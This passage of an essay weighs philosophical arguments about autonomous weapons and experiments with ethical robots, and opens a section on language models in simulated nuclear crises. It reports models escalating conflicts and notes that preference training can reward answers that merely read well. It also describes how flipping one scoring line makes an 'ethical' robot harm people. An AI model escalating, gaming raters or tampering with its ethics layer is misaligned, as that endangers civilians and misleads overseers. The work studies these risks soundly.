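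None of these enemies had surrendered, and the law allowed soldiers to shoot all of them. Walzer accepts this and does not claim that anyone had a duty to spare them. His cases are harder than Scharre's because almost everyone would condemn killing the girl, but reasonable people can disagree about the man in the bath, who might have killed one of Graves's comrades the next day. Graves seems to have objected less to the man's death than to causing it himself. These cases would be as hard to label for training a machine as Rogers's decision on the Vincennes.

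Some soldiers hold fire for more practical reasons. Reed, who fought in Iraq and Ukraine, writes in *Keep the Human in the Loop* that in 2022 he asked his platoon commander for permission to drop a grenade on a Russian observation post in a quiet sector. The commander refused, because the Russians would take revenge and nobody needed to die. Reed doubts that a machine would have reached this decision. A machine probably could, since revenge can be predicted like other events, but only if its designers had told it to consider the enemy's lives as well as the risk to its own side.

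Reed does not think people can be trusted to show restraint. He recalls that the *New York Times* published a former member's account of how a unit Reed had served in shot bound prisoners after a fight. He cannot promise that he would have behaved better. Cases of soldiers holding fire show that people can refuse a lawful killing, but not how often they do.

### Ramos's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ray Ramos (2026) uses an error he made while leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement. He describes a battle in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it.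 Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his and that he was responsible.

Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, so he wants AI to inform such decisions. But he thinks it would be wrong to let AI make them in close combat on the ground. Autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean, where little is ambiguous. On a city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from context and behaviour. Ramos argues that more data and computing power will not enable AI to do this, because it computes rather than judges.

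His case supports the first conclusion much better than the second. He got a fact wrong while exhausted, after several sources had agreed, much as the Patriot operators did in 2003. Nothing in the story required moral insight that a machine would have lacked. The American research organisation CNA (2018) reports that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. It concludes that requiring a person to approve each shot will not eliminate the danger to civilians, and recommends moving some decisions to an earlier stage, when there is more time. This is a reason to improve the whole targeting process, whether or not a machine fires the weapon.

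Ramos's example of the child by the road is stronger, but it shows that the judgement is difficult, not that a computer cannot make it. He needs another argument to show that computing and judging are different in kind.

### No list of rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer such an argument. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never remove. In outline, it runs as follows:

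1. No list of rules can capture moral judgement.
2. A machine can only follow a list of rules.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot make moral judgements.

The claim that no list can capture moral judgement goes back to the philosopher John McDowell's paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979). McDowell followed Aristotle in holding that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". He argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Suppose a programmer, after reading about Scharre's girl, adds the rule "never shoot a young child". The rule then protects a child about to set off a bomb in a crowded market. An exception for bombs would allow the machine to shoot a child whom someone has forced to carry one and who might still put it down. At each step, the programmer sees that the rule needs changing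 by using moral judgement that is not in the rules.

McDowell also drew a deeper reason from Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, then 1004, 1008, and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can state a further rule to correct him, but the pupil can misunderstand that one too. People continue the series alike because they share a training and a sense of what counts as the same, not because a formula in their heads forces the next step. If even arithmetic works like this, McDowell argued, we should not be surprised that a kind person can see what kindness requires without a formula for it.

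Many philosophers accept at least part of this. Jonathan Dancy goes further than most and holds that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Others believe in principles but think that applying them takes judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that almost every rule of conduct needs exceptions.

For the claim about machines, Purves and colleagues rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that separate instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge behind human decisions. The legal scholar John Danaher points out in a blog post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), that this overlooks the bottom-up approach of machine learning, which needs no stated moral rules.

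This objection works because "rules" means something different in each premise. McDowell meant rules that a person could state and apply, such as "do not kill children". A computer follows arithmetical instructions, such as "multiply these two numbers". A program trained to recognise faces consists of such instructions, although nobody can write down the rules for recognising a face. Even if no list of moral rules captures moral judgement, and a computer can only follow arithmetical instructions, it does not follow that the computer cannot judge.

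Children learn kindness from a limited number of examples, without a formula. This weakens the case of a defender who might reply that a machine has no pattern to learn because right actions have nothing in common except being right. McDowell's account, in which the pupil learns through shared training, even seems to allow that a trained machine could learn too.

McDowell could reply that the pupil and the teacher also share human needs and reactions. A machine that has never felt embarrassed might not notice what Orwell noticed about a man holding up his trousers. This is a plausible prediction about how machines will behave, and experiments can test it. It is less obvious than it was in 1979, because large language models learn from text by people who have such reactions.

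Purves and colleagues admit that their premises could be false, but argue that if the premises are true, they hold for every future machine, so progress in AI cannot weaken them. Danaher accepts this reasoning but thinks both premises are too uncertain to be the basis for deciding whether to ban a weapon. He adds that claims about what AI can never do tend to turn out false, and what has happened in the decade since he wrote mostly supports him.

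If McDowell is right that no list of rules states the right answers, no inspector can have a complete specification to check a machine against, even one that learns. The argument therefore helps explain why it is so hard to prove in advance that a machine will exercise judgment, but it does not show that machines cannot.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues make a second argument, meant to hold even if a machine always picks the right target. They think a person's reasons for killing matter morally, as well as the choice of target, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons because it cannot act for reasons at all. The just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how war can be justified, has long required right intention.

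One of their thought experiments is about a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country made up mostly of that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills many enemy soldiers out of hatred, but always within the laws of war. Most people feel that something is wrong with his conduct even though his country is defending itself and every target is lawful.

The soldier in their other case is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he does not see harm to others as a reason to avoid an action. He fights lawfully because those are his orders. Purves and colleagues think we would still be uneasy about sending him to war. Armies cannot screen out every such recruit, but a policy of recruiting them in large numbers would be much worse. They see a force of autonomous weapons as similar to an army of sociopaths because they think machines cannot act for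 reasons. Acting for a reason requires something like a belief that a fact counts in favour of the action, and in their view machines have no such attitudes.

One reply is that the people in danger are owed a correct outcome rather than a good motive. In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and makes mistakes about the facts, so he selects a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time. A machine that cannot act for moral reasons selects one 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier strikes 200 wrong targets and the machine strikes 50. Anyone who prefers the soldier has to accept 150 more wrong attacks so that somebody carries out the other 800 for the right reasons.

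The disagreement depends partly on what makes killing permissible. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes two traditions. In one, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permissibility depends on the killer's intentions. In the other, it depends on whether the target has become liable to attack, for instance by taking part in an unjust threat. On this second view, a gunman firing on a village has no grounds to complain about his killer's motives, and the racist soldier has a vile character but does not wrong the enemies he lawfully kills. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also defend autonomous weapons based on whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than on a simple count of lives saved.

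Even someone who thinks motives matter need not prefer soldiers to autonomous weapons. Real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or revenge, which a machine cannot do. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. On his view, motives are a reason to prefer human troops only if we imagine ideal troops. James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects the argument of Purves and colleagues as unsound.

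Motives matter more in cases like Orwell's. He held fire because he saw a fellow creature. The sociopath would have shot the man with the trousers, and Scharre's girl as well if his orders allowed it. A person's reasons affect what he does wherever the law leaves him a choice. Danaher's 5% therefore has to include lawful but wrong killings, and nobody could measure those by checking the machine's targets against the law. But if the machine spared the girl as reliably as a decent soldier would, this practical worry would disappear. Only the belief that the killings it did carry out were tainted, because they were not done for a moral reason, would remain.

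Purves and colleagues describe this as a strong reason against autonomous weapons, but one that a large enough improvement in performance could outweigh.

### Moral authority and a person's life

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues that capability is the wrong thing to look for. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it.

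Sparrow imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Unsure what to do, Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists. The app reproduces an expert panel's advice very accurately. Adam follows its advice and sleeps well, confident that he did the right thing.

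Two other people in Sparrow's paper rely on experts. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles lets a mechanic decide how to fix his car. Nobody would criticise either of them for not thinking the problem through. Sparrow thinks Adam is different because he has treated a decision about his father's life, which nobody else can make for him, as if it were a calculation that anyone competent could do. If the advice is bad, Brian can reasonably say that it was not his fault, but Adam cannot pass his remorse on to the app.

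Sparrow argues that it also matters who gives moral advice, whereas a calculation is equally good whoever does it. People value moral advice most from someone who has faced a similar choice, and how seriously they take it depends on that person's life and character. Words such as "wisdom", "sincerity" and "compassion" apply to someone who has lived, suffered and had something to lose. On this view, a machine could produce the same sentences, but they would not have the same authority.

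This is persuasive about advice. A soldier troubled by a killing would probably rather talk to Scharre or Ramos than to a program that had read their accounts. The implications for weapons are less clear, because people don't ask weapons for moral guidance. The closest equivalent to Adam is a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon, lets it choose whom to kill, and feels untroubled because its record is excellent. Sparrow's argument suggests that the decision is still the commander's. Ramos, by contrast, accepted within moments that his mistake was his own.

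Adam's case is also less useful as a guide to war because the three people who need organs have as much at stake as he does. If the app were right more often than sons are, they could fairly object to losing out so that he could decide for himself. The same is true of villagers near a target. They would have reason to care whether the commander takes the decision seriously, but mainly because a commander who does is less likely to kill them.

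### The argument from dignity

Many people object to autonomous weapons without relying on a theory of moral judgement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant". Philosophers often explain this reaction by appealing to human dignity. They argue that it degrades a person to die because a machine sorted him into a category, since the machine does not understand what a life is worth. The Martens Clause, first included in an 1899 Hague treaty, may give this argument a legal basis because it protects people under the "laws of humanity". Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), adapted from testimony at a UN meeting, examines whether autonomous killing would breach the clause.

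Leveringhaus doubts that dignity explains what is wrong with autonomous weapons. He accepts that deliberately killing civilians violates their dignity, but says this is true whatever the weapon. The hard case is the enemy soldier, whom it is lawful to attack. The programmer decides that the weapon will attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects which of them to hit. Leveringhaus compares this to mortar fire, which often kills one soldier and not another only because he was in the wrong place. He argues that if such a death is compatible with the soldier's dignity, so is being selected by a machine.

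A critic could answer that the person firing the mortar at least knows what death is and may die himself. Leveringhaus replies that this is not true of all modern warfare. During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, pilots released their bombs at set coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. Either their attacks also violated human dignity, or the lack of a person who appreciates the value of life is not enough reason to condemn autonomous weapons.

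Some defenders of dignity would accept that distant bombing is degrading too. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of dispassion*, connect autonomous weapons with a longer history of systematic killing, including colonial wars and genocide. They think turning violence into an efficient process can lead to more of it. The naked soldier cases lend this some support, because Graves, Orwell and Lussu hesitated after seeing an individual. A pilot at 15,000 feet has few such moments, and a commander whose machine handles thousands of targets has even fewer. This is mainly a worry about what people will do when killing becomes easy, and evidence from wars could confirm or weaken it.

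Others look for a moral difference between an autonomous weapon and a mortar. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that soldiers on opposing sides have something like a contract, under which each gives up the right not to be attacked. They argue that soldiers give up this right only to other human beings, who can understand the value of a life, and that a commander cannot pass the permission to attack on to a machine. In an earlier paper, *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concluded that the usual criticisms did not show every use of autonomous weapons to be unethical, and looked for a similar basis for objecting to them.

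No soldier has signed the contract that would explain why a mortar is acceptable and an autonomous weapon is not, so its terms depend on what soldiers could reasonably agree to. Given the choice, a conscript might well rather face a machine that would reliably accept his surrender than frightened men who might shoot him as he surrendered. It would be odd to tell him that his dignity forbids that choice.

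### The freedom not to shoot

Leveringhaus's own argument fits the held-fire cases better. A soldier with an enemy in his sights can still decide not to kill him, out of pity or mercy, even under orders. An autonomous weapon carries out its programming once it has selected a target, so it removes the last chance to revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus thinks this is a moral loss that supporters of autonomous weapons have to justify by showing large benefits, though he does not claim that the enemy has a right to that chance.

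Designers could build a machine that sometimes holds fire, either by training it on accounts like Scharre's or by programming it to spare lawful targets who pose no immediate threat. That would save some of the people whom soldiers spare. But the army would decide in advance whom its weapons spare, and it could change the rules with a software update. A soldier can refuse to fire even when his commanders want him to, which matters most when their orders are bad. Few armies would buy a weapon that could do the same, and a weapon that disobeyed unpredictably would be dangerous for other reasons.

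### Which arguments would survive a better machine?

In *Should we ban fully autonomous weapons?* (2018), the philosopher of technology Coeckelbergh separates arguments about what machines can do from arguments about what they are. The first group includes the claims that machines miss the details of a situation or lack the emotions that good judgement needs. The second includes the argument that a machine cannot suffer or be in danger, so nothing is at stake for it when it kills.

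We can apply this division by imagining a machine that judges every case as well as a good officer would, including the one with the girl and the radio.

| Argument | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Close combat needs judgement that AI cannot supply (Ramos) | It would fail |
| No list of rules can capture moral judgement, so machines cannot judge (Purves and colleagues) | It would fail, because the machine would be a counterexample |
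| Killing requires the right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | It would stand, unless judging well is enough to have reasons |
| Moral authority depends on a person's life (Sparrow) | It would stand |
| Being killed by a machine violates dignity | It would stand, if it is sound now |
| A soldier can refuse to fire (Leveringhaus) | It would be weaker, but the army would still control when the machine refused |

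Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a reason. If it takes only responding to the right facts in the right way, a sufficiently capable machine would have reasons. If it also takes conscious experience, good behaviour could not show that a machine had reasons, because a machine without experience might behave identically. Better results on tests of judgement would not settle this disagreement.

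More capable AI could therefore show that a machine can choose rightly, but not that people may leave the choice to it. Performance would still matter to Purves and colleagues and to Leveringhaus, who allow that saving enough lives could outweigh their objections. A strict defender of dignity would reject that exchange however many lives it saved. In contrast, Burri (2018) argues in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* that a targeting decision is not morally flawed just because a machine made it.

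The strict position is hard to defend to the people whom a more accurate machine would have saved, but it would be easier to reject if such a machine existed. At present, both sides are mostly arguing about a hypothetical weapon that never mistakes a farmer for a fighter and spares children when it should.

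## Ethical robots that ran out of time

Engineers have built robots that choose their actions by a simple ethical rule, but have tested them only in laboratories, where the worst danger was a pretend hole in the floor. The robots failed because they had to choose between two rescues before it was too late for either. Poor sensors do not explain the failures, since the experimenters gave the robots the location of everything.

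### One robot to save

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, programmed a small wheeled robot, named A after Asimov, to cross an arena without entering a 60-centimetre square that represented a hole. A second robot, H, stood in for a person. H could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

A used a "consequence engine", a program that simulates what would happen after each action the robot might take. Every half second it went through these steps:

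1. It listed about 30 points that A could drive to next.
2. It simulated the next ten seconds for each of them, assuming that H would continue in a straight line at the same speed.
3. It scored the predicted harm to each robot.
4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action that was least harmful to H.

In the paper's simplified example, a score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

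| Robot's action | Harm to the robot | Harm to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot turns right and bumps into the person, because every other action would let her fall. A robot with a strict rule against collisions would let her fall.

When A was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When H was there too, A saved H every time by driving so close that H's obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole.

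### Two robots to save

The team then added another stand-in for a person, H2, at the same distance from the hole, and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post that is also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts:

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A saved both robots | 3 | 9% |
| A saved one robot | 16 | 48% |
| A saved neither | 14 | 42% |

In the runs where A saved neither, there had clearly been enough time to save one. The videos showed A starting towards one robot, turning towards the other, and losing the time it needed to reach either. Winfield and colleagues attribute the successes to chance. Because of small differences in starting times and positions, the engine sometimes predicted danger for one robot first, so A was already on its way when the other came into danger.

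A wavered because its engine started afresh every half second, with no memory of its previous choice. Each new simulation corrected the errors of the last, which helped because H never drove in a perfectly straight line, but nothing committed A to a rescue it had begun. A rule to toss a coin and stick with the result would probably have let A save at least one robot in most of the 14 failed runs. One reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had given his later fictional robots this rule.

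The team left out any such rule because they thought it should be decided "on ethical rather than engineering grounds". That is a good reason not to let a programmer decide whom to save, but a weaker one for letting the robot waver, because hardly any moral theory prefers saving nobody to saving one of two equally deserving people. The 42% failure rate also can't be used to estimate how often such robots would fail elsewhere, because the team arranged the starting positions to make the choice as even as possible.

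### What later versions changed

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine to examine it with a model checker, a tool that goes through every possible run of a program. They proved that the engine never selects an action that it predicts will drop a human into the hole unless all the other actions would too. Like a proof about Arkin's ethical governor, this proof covers how the program acts on its predictions but not whether they are correct.

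They also simulated the two-person dilemma on a grid of 25 squares, where each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. One human never fell in, but the other fell in 71.8% of the time. The robot always moved first to the corner nearest its goal, before it could tell that anyone was in danger. The hole then often lay between it and the second human. The engine simulated only one action ahead, so it could not detect that a harmless move might leave it with only harmful ones.

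In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the method to humanoid robots and put the ethical checks in a separate layer of software. They recommended simulating only a few alternatives to avoid delays, citing research in which people seemed to compare no more than two or three strategies at once.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, added a planner that generates possible rescues, so the ethical layer was no longer limited to evaluating actions generated by the rest of the software. They also added a recorder for investigators, similar to an aircraft's black box. Their robot could therefore plan and explain its choices better, but the dilemma of 2014 remained unsolved. The robot followed Asimov's laws, which, as Bremner and colleagues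 acknowledge, do not settle whom to save when a robot can reach only one of two people.

### From ethical to aggressive in one line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how easily someone could misuse an ethical robot. Their experiment used two buttons on the floor, one that brought a reward and one that brought a penalty. A robot assistant had information about which was which, but a second robot, standing in for a human, did not. The assistant could stay where it was, go to either button, or point to either one, and it predicted that the human would go wherever it pointed.

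For each option, the assistant calculated how good the outcome would be for the human, q_h, and for itself, q_e. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the formulas in an earlier version of the paper. Only the line that combined these two values into a final score differed between the three robots:

| Robot | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Points to the right button if the human is heading for the wrong one |
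| Competitive | q_e | Goes to the right button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | −q_h | Points to the wrong button if the human is heading for the right one |

A weapon that spares civilians has to predict where they will be and what would hurt them. Arkin's governor, for example, searches for the firing position with the least expected harm. Reversing the sign in that calculation would make it search for the position with the most. The change could come from an enemy hacker, a commander who wants a massacre, or a careless programmer, and tests of the original software would not reveal it. An army would also have to verify that each weapon in the field still runs the version it tested.

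Vanderelst and Winfield consider hacking the most serious risk. They discuss making the robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version of their paper, a robot that failed this check would shut down, but in the 2018 version it would keep operating without its ethical rules. Shutting down is better for an armed drone on its way to attack a town, but a weapon defending the town would leave people unprotected if it shut down.

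In 2016 they advocated ethical robots, supported by regulation, but by 2018 they had serious doubts about building ethical decisions into any robot on which lives depend. For weapons, those doubts go further than the experiment justifies. A weapon without a model of civilians can still kill them, and an attacker who takes control of it already has a weapon. The experiment is a stronger reason to protect the scoring line than to leave it out.

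### The cost of looking ahead

The robot in the grid simulation needed to look further ahead, but each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences to check. If a machine has 10 options at each of 8 steps, there are 100 million possible sequences. At a millisecond each, checking them all takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A computer a thousand times faster would need 100 seconds, but three more steps would bring the time back to 28 hours.

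Winfield's robot would have run into this problem if it had planned even two actions ahead. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 30 ten-second actions in half a second. Simulating every pair of actions would have taken about 15 seconds, as long as a whole run of the experiment with one robot to save. Simulating every sequence of three would have taken nearly eight minutes.

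Programmers can save time by having the machine discard unpromising options early. If it keeps only 3 of the 10 options at each step, it has 6,561 sequences to check, which takes under seven seconds. But it may discard the right one. A programmer might reasonably tell it to reject any action that immediately harms a person. In Winfield's simplified example, that would rule out the collision, the only action that saves her. Assuming H would keep driving straight was another shortcut. It worked because H was a simple robot, but people who see a weapon coming may run in any direction.

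### Complexity and moral theories

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, asks how much computation a machine would need to follow the main moral theories. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. They call it intractable if the time grows faster than any such power, for example by doubling with each added item.

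Stenseke's introductory example is a salad bar. Some ingredients are good separately but terrible together, so finding the best salad means tasting every combination. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion, which would take about 34 years at one per second. An air force choosing which of 30 bridges to bomb faces a similar problem. Losing any one bridge may do little harm to civilians, while losing a particular two could cut a town off from its hospital. Assessing the bridges one at a time takes only 30 checks but misses the harm from losing both. Checking all 435 pairs would catch it, but would miss harm that arises only when three bridges are destroyed.

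He finds that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, especially if the machine has to satisfy the theory's ideal perfectly:

| Theory | What the machine has to do | Where the difficulty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results | Find the plan with the best results | The number of plans, uncertain causes and effects, and surroundings that change and are partly hidden |
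| Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules | Apply general rules to particular cases | Other people's strategies, logical inference and the meaning of moral terms |
| Virtue ethics, which judges actions by good character | Learn good conduct from experience | The amount of experience that learning requires |

Programmers therefore cannot solve the problem by choosing a different ethical theory. A machine can quickly check a short list of fixed prohibitions, which is one attraction of Arkin's design, but it may again run out of time when it has to work out what a general duty such as "take feasible precautions" requires.

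Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", but nobody expects military officers to be perfect either. Such results usually describe the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be much easier. Chess programs use shortcuts to beat every human player without examining every possible game, and those shortcuts are tested in millions of games with clear winners. A shortcut for moral decisions is harder to test. Once engineers agree on a moral standard, they can measure the shortcut's errors on problems small enough for a computer to solve completely, but not on the large problems for which they need the shortcut.

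### A dilemma that no program can always decide

Some problems are beyond any program, however much time it has. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, Checker, existed, someone could write another program, Contrary, that reads a program's code and uses Checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own code. If Checker predicts that it would stop, Contrary runs for ever, and otherwise Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so a Checker that is always correct cannot exist.

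Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) turn this into a moral dilemma in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. A woman with a criminal past has written the control software for a railway switch. The software may be harmless, or some rare input may make it send a trolley into a group of workers. A robot guard has the full code and must release her if the software is harmless and detain her if it is not. The code completely determines the right answer, and the robot has unlimited time to find it.

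They prove that no algorithm can always find that answer, even if the switch software is certain to finish quickly on every input. The proof covers programs that finish within c·n + c steps on any input of length n, where c is a fixed number. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every such program, whether some input would make it carry out a particular instruction.

The proof converts the halting problem into the guard's problem. For any program B, one can write switch software that, given an input of length n, simulates the first n steps of B and diverts the trolley only if B has stopped by then. Each run is short, but the software will divert the trolley on some input if and only if B eventually stops. A guard who could always judge the switch software could therefore solve the halting problem.

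In a military version, drones land on suspicious vehicles, inspect the software of their autopilots, and use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. The theorem implies that any such drone will misjudge some possible program or never reach a decision about it.

Englert and colleagues do not claim that people could do better, and they concede that the undecidable cases may be rare and artificial. As a partial remedy, they recommend requiring manufacturers to supply a proof of correctness that a computer can check. Such a check always finishes, and a guard who approved only software with a valid proof would never approve a malicious program, although he would also reject some harmless ones. This works well for a railway, which can keep its old switch, but it does not help the drone, which cannot treat every lorry without a proof as an enemy.

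### The drone that never decides

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues more broadly that a machine that has learned its moral principles from data cannot be a moral agent, because nobody can guarantee that it will always reach a decision. In his thought experiment, a drone is about to bomb enemy aircraft at a base when civilians gather nearby, apparently as human shields. The drone has to weigh its mission against collateral damage and international law. If its calculation never ends, it carries on with the strike without having decided to. He argues from the halting problem that no "Moral Checking Machine" could establish beforehand whether the drone would reach a decision.

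The halting problem does not stop engineers from proving that a particular program will finish, and they often do. It only rules out a checker that works for every possible program. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it always finishes, even if nobody understands how it reached its answer. A language model produces its answer piece by piece and could in principle go on indefinitely, but its operators can limit the length. Passamonti makes a stronger point when he says that people cannot inspect what such a system has learned. That makes it hard to know whether the system will decide well, which is a separate problem from whether it will reach a decision at all.

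He also assumes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action". People can be indecisive too, and weapons under human control can fire by default, as may have happened in the Patriot shootdown near Karbala. If human thought is a kind of computation, Turing's theorem also applies to people. Even if it isn't, people have only seconds to act and no known method for solving the halting problem.

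### Deadlines and safe defaults

Passamonti's drone is flawed because it attacks when it fails to decide. Its designers could reverse this by adding a timer that aborts the strike unless the moral calculation has finished and approved it by a set time. The timer only has to count, not predict whether the calculation will finish, so the drone as a whole always reaches an outcome. Arkin's governor similarly blocks, by default, every attack that it has no positive reason to permit.

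A deadline also limits the damage from slow searches. The program can keep the best answer it has found so far and use it when time runs out. It will then always answer in time, but Stenseke's trade-off between the best answer and a feasible one still applies, so nobody can guarantee that the answer will be right.

This solution only works if the default is safe. Aborting is usually safe when the target is a row of parked aircraft, because the air force can attack later. Winfield's robot had no safe default, because if it did nothing, both of the other robots reached the hole. A deadline would still have helped by forcing it to choose which one to save, but someone would have had to decide how it should choose.

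Air defence can be like this too. Suppose an unidentified object is approaching a barracks. If it is a missile, it will kill 30 soldiers unless the battery shoots it down. If it is a friendly military aircraft, shooting it down will kill the 2 people aboard. With p as the probability that it is a missile, the expected number of deaths is 30p if the battery holds fire and 2(1 − p) if it fires, so firing leads to fewer expected deaths whenever p is above about 6%. If the aircraft would instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard, that threshold rises to about 91%.

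| Possible harmless aircraft | Expected deaths if the battery holds fire, at p = 50% | Expected deaths if it fires, at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft with 2 aboard | 15 | 1 |
| Airliner with 290 aboard | 15 | 145 |

Neither default is safe in both cases. The choice between them depends on what kind of aircraft might be there, which is part of what the machine has run out of time to determine. The calculation also counts every death equally, which not everyone would accept.

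Designers can sometimes add an option that does little harm whatever the facts turn out to be, such as sounding an alarm so that the soldiers take cover. They can also let the system wait to decide until the last moment when an interceptor could still reach the object. After that, waiting is a decision not to fire. American forces tried both defaults with the Patriot in 2003, first letting it fire unless somebody stopped it and later forbidding crews to fire without permission.

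## Language models in simulated wars

Unlike Arkin's governor and Winfield's robots, which follow rules and formulas that a programmer wrote, a large language model can answer moral questions that no programmer anticipated. Since 2024, researchers have tested this ability by having language models lead or advise states in simulated wars and recording their choices. These wars have no real casualties, which limits what researchers can conclude from them, but they are still the main published evidence on how learned moral judgement performs in decisions about whether to kill.

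### How a language model learns to give moral answers

The developer first trains a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right words more likely. The network can better predict how a story about a soldier who shot a prisoner continues if it has picked up how people react to such acts. The collection includes court judgments and soldiers' memoirs, but also war propaganda and arguments for massacre, and at this stage the network can continue any of them.

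A later stage makes some of these continuations more likely than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the developer uses their choices to train a second network that scores answers. In the usual formula, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal scores mean 50%, and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. The model's own comparisons also replace some of the human ones.

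This seemed to answer the codifiability objection, that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. A principle such as "avoid needless harm" is a rule, but the model applies it using what it has learned from many examples about which harms are needless. A current model given a description of Scharre's girl with the radio will readily explain why the soldiers should not shoot her.

A model's explanation may be better than its decision would be, because the people who compare its answers during training see only text. Training therefore rewards answers that read well to these raters, regardless of what would happen if a commander acted on the answers. Training can also hide disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls off a strike and 40% prefer one that goes ahead, the first answer gets a slightly higher score. If the developer trains hard for high scores, the model may then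 give that answer almost every time, with no sign that many raters disagreed. It is also unclear whether a model will make the same choice when the wording or setting changes, and whether its stated reasons have anything to do with its choice.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The first experiments were small. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented nations, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had newer models play longer games, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each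 model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

In every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement.
2. It predicted its opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and chose an action without knowing what the other side had chosen.

The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw the actions described only in words, but Payne gave each one a number for scoring. Surrender was −95, a return to the positions before the crisis was 0, a nuclear strike on a military target was 450 and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. The side with the higher number usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, there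 was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

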